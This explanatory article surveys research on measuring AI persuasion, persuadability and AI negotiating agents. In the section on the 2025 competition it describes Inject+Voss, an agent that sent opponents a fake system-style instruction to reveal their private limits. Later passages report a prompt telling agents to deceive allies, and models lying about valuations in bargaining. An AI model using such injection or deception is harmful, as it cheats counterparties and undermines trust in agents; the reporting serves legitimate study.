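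Which score is more useful depends on its purpose. A company that wants an agent to sell its products needs to know what the model will do as released, refusals included. Someone worried about misuse also needs to know what the model could do if a user got around its safeguards. Developers can measure this more directly by testing a model before its final safety training. OpenAI did so for o1 in MakeMePay and found little difference: the model got payments in 24% of conversations before the safety measures and 27% after, while its share of the money fell from 5% to 4%. For the related models o1-mini and o1-preview, the safety measures reduced both figures significantly.

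Differences in willingness therefore explain part of the disagreement, which is not evidence that persuasive ability varies from task to task. A correlation of 0.34 is still low, but it may be higher without any refusals, because the researchers measured indirect refusals, such as correcting a claim, only in the false-claim test.

### Persuasion or general capability?

Tests can also agree because they track general capability rather than persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested every model on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then averaged the two results into a capability score. The ranking from the stated-belief test correlated more closely with the capability ranking (0.90) than with the ranking from any other persuasion test. The correlation with capability was 0.58 for MakeMeSay and −0.04 for MakeMePay. It was −0.57 for the false-claim test, because the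 more capable models declined more often.

When the researchers controlled for model capability, the average correlation among the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs changed much more. The correlation between the stated-belief test and the test about eating less meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01. Those two may have been correlated only because models that know more and follow instructions better scored higher on both.

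However, the adjustment may also remove some persuasive ability. Knowing more facts is plausibly part of what makes a model persuasive, since the AI systems that beat champion debaters seem to have done so by supplying more information. The low figure after adjustment shows that a high score on some of the tests adds little to what an ordinary capability test would reveal, but not that the tests are unrelated to persuasion.

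### How often models persuade unasked

All nine tests instruct the model to persuade, so they don't measure how often it tries to persuade people without being told to. That frequency is separate from both ability and willingness. It matters to a shop whose chatbot should only explain the refund policy but talks customers out of claiming refunds.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge and had five models discuss them with simulated users. Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique from a list of 40. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one.

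A reply can count toward these figures without being an attempt to change someone's mind. The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People who ask for advice usually want reasons, and an honest answer that gives them would count as a logical appeal. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a message can use a technique without being persuasive. Because nearly every reply counted, the total can't show which models persuade unasked more than others.

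The mix of techniques is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence than the other models, and Qwen3 relied more on encouragement and positive emotion. When the researchers told models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. A test that tells a model to persuade may therefore be a poor measure of how it influences people without that instruction.

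*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition and studied real people. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the versions instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the others.

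More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. On policy, both versions changed opinions more often than a set of written cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

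The same model's success also varied by subject. It did best with investments and worst with supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. The cards were unusually effective in the supplement experiments, which may explain some of this variation. Still, the listeners were people, so the evidence that persuasion scores don't carry over between tasks doesn't come only from simulated persuadees.

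### Do simulated persuadees respond as people do?

Seven of the nine tests used one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the listener. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated parts of two of these tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The listener's instructions may matter more. In the test about eating less meat, the listener plays either an easily persuaded persona or a resistant one, and the rankings from the two personas had a correlation of −0.30.

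Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either responds like a person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong in 41 to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so replacing one simulated persuadee with another could leave the same error in the results.

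Part of that error came from the models favouring replies that stayed close to the original post, when replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people. But the task is hard, because a model knows the poster only from one post. It is difficult to say how much of the error is specific to language models without knowing how well other people would do at the same task.

A simulated persuadee can also be too easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared arguments by GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated persuadees changed their beliefs more in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition moved a persuadee's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by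 less than one.

The researchers also built a persuadee that keeps a record of several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. A language model that judged how human each conversation seemed gave this version 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0, and the ordinary simulated persuadee 64.7. In a ranking of five leading models and the repeating program as persuaders, the program came second with the ordinary persuadee and last with the new one. The choice of simulated persuadee can therefore change how persuaders rank.

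It is less certain that the new version predicts people better. In a small test on one topic, all the simulated persuadees ended up about equally close to individual people's final beliefs. Other people who had started with similar views ended up about as close. The ordinary simulated persuadees may change their beliefs about as much as people typically do, but in response to the wrong things.

Testing an AI only on an overly rational listener can also mislead, by underestimating the AI's effect on people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which a persuader reveals facts selectively to win support for one of three policy proposals. The first listener was a program that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. When OpenAI's o3 had to find out those values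 by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With people as listeners, o3 did better than the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically clear only when it could see what the listener knew and valued.

Researchers have only partly checked automated tests of persuasiveness against people. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, methods that score arguments agreed strongly with people, but methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour had mixed results. In their own test of judging arguments, GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts.

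These doubts matter less when the real listener will also be an AI agent. If Tom's agent will negotiate with a shop's agent, a language model is the right kind of listener to test it on. But it should be the model the shop uses, because results in the transfer game depended far more on the holder than on the requester.

### How little of this is bargaining

Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded tournaments because a model's result depends on which other models take part. This rule is sensible for comparing persuaders, but it excludes many of the tests that most resemble negotiation, including Diplomacy. In the nine tests they used, the listener never makes a counteroffer or wants something the persuader has. MakeMePay comes closest to negotiation, but its persuader is asking for a gift. The researchers also included only tests whose code they could obtain and run, and they altered some to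 fit a common set-up.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) partly fills this gap by measuring manipulation by six models in six settings, one of which was bargaining over 100 tokens. After three rounds of discussion, each agent states how much it values the tokens, and the program divides them in proportion to the two statements. If both agents state 50, each gets 50 tokens, but if one states 150 and the other 50, the first gets 75. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the agent's true value by more than 10%.

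They ranked the models by how much each manipulated when allowed to. Across five of the settings, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most successfully in a debate was the least misleading when selling a product. With only six models, the correlation between any two settings is very uncertain, but the low average fits what Dementaviciute and colleagues found for manipulation.

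The causes of manipulation also differed. In bargaining, a fine for lying had about twice as much effect as instructions about honesty. In the debate, where a model argued for a false claim before three simulated jurors, the jurors' existing beliefs mattered most. A penalty could therefore reduce lying by a company's bargaining agent but make little difference to how the same model argues in a debate.

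The debate score measures how far a model moved the jurors' beliefs, while the bargaining and sales scores measure how often a model lied or misled. We would expect a low correlation between them if the ability to persuade and the willingness to deceive are separate. The bargaining games also paired each model with a copy of itself, so they can't show which model would get the better deal from a common opponent.

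## Whether talk changes the terms of a deal

Tests of AI bargaining usually score an agent by the price it gets. Suppose a shop's agent would sell a lamp for as little as $60, a customer's agent would pay as much as $100, and they settle on $85. The surplus is $40, and the shop gets $25 of it, or 62.5%. A seller's surplus share is

(price − seller's cost) / (buyer's value − seller's cost)

and the buyer gets the rest. If the two sides fail to agree, both score zero. This measure puts a lamp and a house on the same scale, but it doesn't reveal how the shop got its 62.5%.

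### Ways to get a good price without a good argument

The shop's agent may have convinced the customer's agent that the lamp was rare. It may also have asked for $110, received an offer of $60 and agreed to split the difference, which gives $85. If it had asked for $100, splitting the difference would have given $80 and an even division of the surplus. The higher asking price is worth 12.5 percentage points here, even if nobody's opinion of the lamp changes. (In practice an asking price can also persuade, because a high one may suggest that the lamp is valuable.)

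Patience matters too. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses some of its value with each round of delay. Let δ be the fraction of the value that remains for one side after a round of waiting. If both sides know everything about each other and the seller makes the first offer, the seller gets

(1 − δ of the buyer) / (1 − δ of the seller × δ of the buyer)

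of the surplus. When δ is 0.9 for both, this comes to about 53%, or a price of $81. If the customer is in more of a hurry, with a δ of 0.86, it comes to about 62%, and the price rises to $85. People's behaviour fits this pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices and experienced traders took more of the surplus.

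The shop might also have a better model, which could argue better, make better offers or make fewer mistakes. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause of a good price | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Words | The same agents making the same offers, with different messages or none |
| Opening offers | The same agents, starting from prices the researcher assigns |
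| Patience | The same agents, with different costs of delay |
| The model | Another model with the same instructions, goods and opponents |

### Bargaining with a program that ignores words

*TERMS-Bench* shows how much of a good result can come from offers alone. The model under test negotiates against a program that sets prices by a formula, based on the program's reservation price, urgency and temperament and the offers made so far. GPT-5.2 then puts each of the program's decisions into words. The model under test can write anything, but its messages don't affect what the program offers or accepts.

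The thirteen models still got very different results. Each took part in 1,800 negotiations, and a deal was possible in two-thirds of them. In those, Claude Opus 4.6 took 69% of the surplus on average and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro took 52%, although both closed more than 99% of the possible deals. One model's average share can therefore be 17 percentage points larger than another's without either model persuading anyone.

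GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, took only 19%, compared with 39% for a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its limit with every offer. Under that rule, a seller with a limit of $60 who opens at $120 goes next to $102 and then to about $89. A version of the rule that moves only 1% each time took 27%, so the best models' success did not come from refusing to budge.

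The test also measures whether the counterpart's words affect the model. Some versions of the counterpart program use a tone that matches their temperament, while others bargain in a similar way but reveal little about it in their wording. A friendly tone signals that the program will concede more, so a shrewd opponent should hold out for a better deal. Yet all thirteen models got a smaller share when the tone revealed the temperament. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine of the models it was too large to attribute to chance. The study attributes part of the loss to models conceding too much to friendly counterparts.

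This is good evidence of susceptibility, because the wording made the models accept worse terms. But the effect may be smaller in ordinary commerce. It shrank for all eleven models tested when the negotiations were based on real Amazon products and their past prices, perhaps because the models had a public price to refer to.

### The same agents with and without words

Researchers can find out what an agent's words add by having the same agents exchange only offers and comparing the results. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supply-chain study of 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the goods is.

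When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini negotiated in words, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus, compared with 51.3% when they could send only numbers. Conversation therefore raised the seller's share by 9.4 percentage points, which would add almost $4 to the price of the lamp. With Google's mid-range and top models, conversation helped the buyer, whose share fell when the models could send only numbers.

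Unlike the results from scrambling messages between copies of Cicero and changing the appeals in the transfer game, these results show that talk can change the terms of a deal. They don't show that one agent persuaded the other. A talkative buyer might accidentally reveal that demand is strong. A model may also work out its offer partly by writing the message, so removing the message could change the offer. Researchers could separate the effect of writing a message from the effect of receiving it by having the agents write messages that the other side never receives.

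Liang and Xu also varied patience, by telling both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side. They then estimated how much each of four factors contributed to variation in the surplus split. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that these factors explained. The model's capability, the strength of demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. The analysis doesn't show how much talk matters, because the presence or absence of messages was not one of the four factors.

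An agent's patience in bargaining depends partly on its instructions. A company can tell its agent to act as if it could wait for months, whatever a delay would really cost. In the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was because the prompts stated it. A real agent would have to convince the other side that it could wait, so the effect of patience would depend partly on persuasion.

### The 2025 competition

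*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of AI bargaining, a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over the price of a chair and over rental and employment contracts with several issues to settle. Liang and Xu cite the most recent count, 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. The results below come from a slightly earlier version, with 180,098 negotiations and 278 participants.

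The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The researchers examined the conversations separately and found that agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language.

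Warmer agents reached deals more often. In the price negotiations, they also claimed more value on average when failed negotiations counted as zero. More dominant agents claimed more value too, both overall and among completed deals. However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe them as more prone to deadlock, which reduced their advantage.

In the contract negotiations, warmer agents earned more points overall but fewer per completed deal. As a hypothetical example, if a warm agent reached a deal in nine of ten negotiations and took 45% of the surplus each time, it would average 40.5% over all ten. A ruthless agent that reached six deals and took 60% each time would average 36%. Comparing only completed deals is also slightly unfair to warm agents, since they probably close some difficult deals that a ruthless agent would have lost.

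An agent in the competition called The Art of the Deal had a prompt that called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study. Other agents often walked away from it without a deal, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 did much better. It was prompted to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned from listening to get as much as possible out of the deal.

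The study can't show that kind words win better terms, because people wrote the prompts themselves, and someone who asks for empathy may also ask the agent to compromise early. The statistical model includes warmth and dominance but not the opening offers or how fast the agent conceded, so a warm agent might have closed more deals because it made more generous offers, and its thanks might have made no difference. To test the wording alone, researchers could fix the offers in advance and have a model write warm and cold messages to go with them.

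One successful agent, Inject+Voss, clearly relied on words. It sent its opponents a request for three offers, from an opening offer to a final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. The request looked like an instruction from the system the opponents ran on. Some opponents believed it and revealed their private limits, and according to MIT Sloan, Inject+Voss did especially well at claiming value. The message contained no offer, so any gain from it came from the deception.

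The overall winner, NegoMate, owed its success to written preparation. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, its prompt made it analyse its aims, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. This probably improved both its offers and its arguments, but the competition doesn't show how much each contributed to the win.

### Tougher demands in the conquest game

In the conquest game *Cooperate to Compete*, agents won less often when they could not negotiate. O'Neill and colleagues also tried changing how the agents negotiated, and began by looking at how people played. Over the same 82 starting positions, people won 41.5% of games and a mixed group of AI agents won 22.0%. People were much less generous, promising to send troops to an opponent about 6 times per 100 deals, compared with 38 times for the agents.

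The researchers then wrote three new prompts. The first told agents to propose deals that favoured themselves more, and the second told them to seek more military support from opponents. Each of these two raised the win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. The third told agents to deceive when necessary and raised the win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, or from 36 wins to 53 over 162 starting positions.

The first two prompts mainly changed what the agents asked for. Their results suggest that language models start from terms that are too generous, but are weak evidence about whether better wording would have helped. The third prompt came closer to changing how the agents talked, but an agent that expects to deceive its allies may also attack them at better moments, and the researchers did not hold the agents' moves fixed. Limiting an agent to a single negotiating partner lowered its win rate to 16.7%, which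 suggests that much of the value of talking comes from being able to choose whom to deal with.

### Does the better model win?

Contests between models are a popular way to compare negotiators. In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models that examines which model comes out ahead and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

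A single winner may be hard to name because, in Liang and Xu's results, stronger models did better within one company's range, but capability was a poor guide across companies. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. When selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's top Qwen model kept only 27%, whereas Google's top Gemini model kept 48%.

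When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus also varied by company. It was about 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The order was the same when the agents could send only numbers, so some of the largest differences between models seem to come from how they make and accept offers rather than from what they write.

Capability had a clearer effect on avoiding bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. A buyer's agent might get an excellent price because a weak seller model miscalculated, and its share of the surplus would be the same as if it had argued well.

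Comparisons with people have the same limitation. *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached just before the task. It also finds that scores based only on deals don't show differences between models in deception, arithmetic and following instructions. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models did about equally well in a trading game. Statistical programs built for the game did better than both by making aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

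### Agents that bargain for real people

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. The most detailed public evidence on agents that represent individuals comes from Anthropic, which has run two markets among its own employees. In the first, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 people about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals people honored by exchanging the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

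Anthropic ran the same market four times in all. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. They may somewhat overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because part of its advantage could come from finding better trading partners.

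Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't show that Opus argued better. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The asking prices already differed by $20 before any haggling, which is most of the $30 difference in sale prices.

It is hard to tell from a transcript whether an argument changed the price. In one sale of a folding bike, Opus represented both sides. The seller's agent suggested about $75. The buyer's agent, which had been instructed to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed out that the bike needed repairs and offered $55. They settled at $65, halfway between the two. The mention of repairs may have made $55 seem reasonable, or the seller's agent may have simply split the difference. Finding out would require rerunning the negotiation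 without the argument about repairs.

The experiment helps separate tough talk from high asking prices. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and these agents sold items for about $6 more. But the same participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gain fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. Since participants chose their own instructions, this comparison is weaker than the one between models.

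People barely noticed when their agent had done badly. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Customer satisfaction may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

In the second market, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books that employees in six offices had brought in. To deal with the problem of self-chosen instructions, Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

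By contrast, prompts had clear effects in the 2025 competition. Anthropic also notes some tension between *Project Deal* and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people write prompts affects how their agents perform. The relative importance of models and prompts depends on how much each one varies, which may explain the different results. The competition attracted people who spent days refining their prompts, and some of them found tricks such as Inject+Voss's fake instruction. *Project Deal* relied on interviews of less than ten minutes and compared two models of very different strength.

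An agent may also get poor terms because it doesn't know what its owner wants or doesn't keep to it. In *Project Swap*, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic blames the market's shortcomings mostly on missing information of this kind. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. The agent apparently counted this as a success because the usual price was $1,000, so the seller may not have needed to persuade it.

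The same article reports that buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more. A small change in price can be a larger change in surplus share. On the $85 lamp, 2% is $1.70, or about 4% of the surplus. Anthropic has begun to consider how far a strong agent should press such an advantage. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

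Neither of Anthropic's reports describes a market in which agents could send only offers. The company could add one fairly easily, since it can rerun a market with the same people's preferences and the same goods. This would show whether Opus's advantage over Haiku comes from better offers or from what it writes, because an advantage that came from its writing would disappear when both could send only numbers.

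## When yielding to an argument is a fault

If persuasion can change the terms of a deal, an agent's owner has to decide how far the agent should yield to it. One view is that every concession under pressure is a weakness. Another is that an agent that never yields to good reasons will miss deals that suit both sides and repeat its own mistakes. An AI shopkeeper that Anthropic tested in 2025 provides examples for both views.

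### A shopkeeper that was too soft and too stubborn

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. They persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

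The same agent ignored good reasons. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Another pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free, but it kept doing so. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so a test based only on its reply would have wrongly recorded a change of mind.

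Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer Claude models ran the shop more profitably but had similar lapses. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the shop's agents were ready to sign. They rightly dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted to name the shop's new AI manager "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper believed the claim and, after a further suggestion, announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive.

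### What each view gets right

The case for firmness is that negotiation differs from ordinary conversation. The other side wants concessions and can keep asking with almost no effort. The agent often can't check the other side's claims, and an argument that works once may work on every copy of the same model. A wrong refusal usually loses one sale, and the customer can still appeal to a person, whereas a weakness that customers discover can cost money every day. If a model can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, letting it consider them has little benefit.

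A negotiator should be open to argument because the other side often knows something useful. If Mara's agent ignored Tom's remark about the sticking hammers, it would keep asking $550 and lose buyers who tried the piano. Similarly, a fair hearing requires a judge whom either party could persuade, but the judge should not decide cases by the skill of the advocates, as Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

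An agent's yield rate, the share of arguments after which it changes its answer or action, can't show which view is right. Suppose agent A yields to 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, agent B yields to half of each, and agent C never yields. Each time an agent yields, its owner gains $10 if the argument was sound and loses $10 if it was unsound.

| Agent | Yield rate when half the arguments are sound | Result of 50 sound and 50 unsound arguments | Result of 10 sound and 90 unsound arguments |
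|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $300 gain | $100 loss |
| B | 50% | No gain or loss | $400 loss |
| C | 0% | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

A and B yield equally often when sound and unsound arguments are equally common, but only A can tell them apart. Once unsound arguments outnumber sound ones by more than four to one, even A's owner would do better with C. The two views therefore differ partly on facts, namely how well an agent can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, what mix of arguments it will meet, and what each mistake costs. A refund desk with a generous reputation may attract mostly unsound arguments, while an agent that buys parts from long-standing suppliers may hear mostly sound ones.

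Cicero's low susceptibility has the same ambiguity. People changed its planned moves less than half as often as they changed one another's, which could mean that it rejected bad suggestions or that it largely ignored all suggestions. People also lied to it more, so the suggestions it received may have been worse. To find out, researchers could have experts rate each suggestion without knowing who received it, then calculate separate yield rates for good and bad suggestions.

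### Splitting the yield rate

Good persuasion is easier to separate from bad when questions have known answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. If a model answered correctly, the researchers argued for a plausible wrong answer, and if it answered wrongly, they argued for the right one. Each conversation contained three persuasive messages, and the model answered the original question again after each one. The table shows four models' results on the knowledge questions.

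| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85% | 68% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 2 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted the most corrections because it accepted nearly everything. Tan and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's lower acceptance rate as a sign that more capable models become stubborn, but GPT-4o was also the best of the nine models at telling the two kinds of message apart on these questions. The evidence of stubbornness is stronger on the safety questions, where GPT-4o accepted only 26% of corrections. Llama-3.1-8B yielded too readily on those questions, accepting 72% of corrections but also abandoning 94% of its correct answers.

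Giving reasons did not help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Merely repeating an answer to the two OpenAI models corrected 78% of their wrong answers and overturned 32% of their correct ones, averaged across both subjects. Adding evidence raised these figures by similar amounts, to 86% and 41%. For the seven open models, repetition alone worked as well as any argument.

In this test, GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the messages on both sides, so the arguments for true answers were not necessarily better than those for false ones. A listener could score well by relying on what it already knew. This limits what the test shows about bargaining, because Mara's agent can't judge a claim about Tom's budget that way.

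Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, examined only resistance to false arguments. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four rounds. Without any added persuasive tactics, GPT-4o-mini resisted in 72% of cases on average and Llama 3.2-3B in 3.5%. Larger models did not always resist more. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B resisted in 49% of cases, and a version ten times larger resisted in 33%. The models resisted least on medical questions, in 18% of cases on average.

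In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini resisted in 84% of cases on general knowledge, but in the study by Tan and colleagues it abandoned 71% of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, while Tan and colleagues used difficult professional ones. A yield rate therefore also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. In a negotiation, an agent may be quite sure of its owner's budget but have little idea what a used piano is worth.

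### What moves a model besides good reasons

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive and harder to persuade. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some let users switch this off. The researchers paired seven models in ten configurations and had each argue for a wrong answer to questions that the listener had answered correctly. When the persuader sent its reasoning along with its message, the listener adopted the wrong answer 21 percentage points more often on average. When the listener reasoned first, it adopted the wrong answer less often, by 3 points if the persuader had kept its reasoning private and by 10 points if the persuader had shared it.

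To test whether good reasoning is what persuades, the researchers took one pair of small models and replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text.

| Text added to the persuasive message | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 66% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62% |
| Random text of the same length | 62% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 71% |
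| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32% |

Text that contained no reasoning produced most of the gain that reasoning did. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning did worse than adding nothing, perhaps because it contradicted the message. The rates are specific to this set-up, where the right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. When the researchers swapped the two in a separate check, the differences between models remained but the rates changed.

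In the experiments with human listeners, AI systems that made more factual claims changed more minds. This small model responded to longer messages even when they contained no claims, so an opponent might get better terms from a similar agent by writing more, which would be a bad reason to yield whatever the message said.

Claims of authority are another risk. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a test of how models handle fallacies, describes a model that kept its answer about the first American train when the persuader merely disagreed, but gave way when the persuader cited testimony to Congress by the chief historian of a supposed Smithsonian institute. In their study of Reddit arguments, Chen and colleagues found that models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility and less to emotion. Purely emotional replies changed the minds of 42% of the people they were addressed to, but only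 24% of the models playing those people. A dishonest negotiator might therefore persuade an AI agent more easily by inventing an expert than by appealing to emotion.

### Disputes with no right answer

Many negotiations have no single correct outcome, because reasonable people can disagree about a fair price or refund. Suttle and Lillis studied such disagreements using fifteen court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials, reading one argument from each side in each trial. Some of these judges were the same model with different reasoning settings.

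The researchers measured how much the advocates' identity mattered. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

The advocates argue each side equally often on average, so a judge that arguments never swayed would give each about half the wins and score 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 cases, the score would be 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 70% of cases. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

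A low score can mean that a judge has formed its own view, or that it can't tell which argument is better and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides, which should not change the verdict. In the other, they had the judge decide a case without arguments, then showed it one argument for the opposite verdict.

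| Judge | Persuadability | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 have similar scores for different reasons. GPT-5.1 usually kept its verdict in both tests, so it seems to have relied on its own analysis. GPT-5-nano gave in to most one-sided arguments, and when the order of the two arguments was swapped, it changed its verdict more often than a coin toss would. It looked firm only because two opposing arguments moved it about equally. DeepSeek-chat was easy to persuade with one argument, but when it read two, its choice depended more on who had written them than on their order.

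Siding with the stronger advocate is less clearly good judgment. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Like the AI judges, both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least convincing, while neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may have been responding partly to qualities that lawyers don't value. There is also some evidence that substance mattered. An advocate given a summary of the arguments made in the real case beat an otherwise identical advocate in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

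The order test is useful for negotiation because it doesn't require an agreed right answer. A company could show its agent the same offer and the same two arguments in both orders. If the agent's decision often changed with the order, it would be unfit to weigh arguments.

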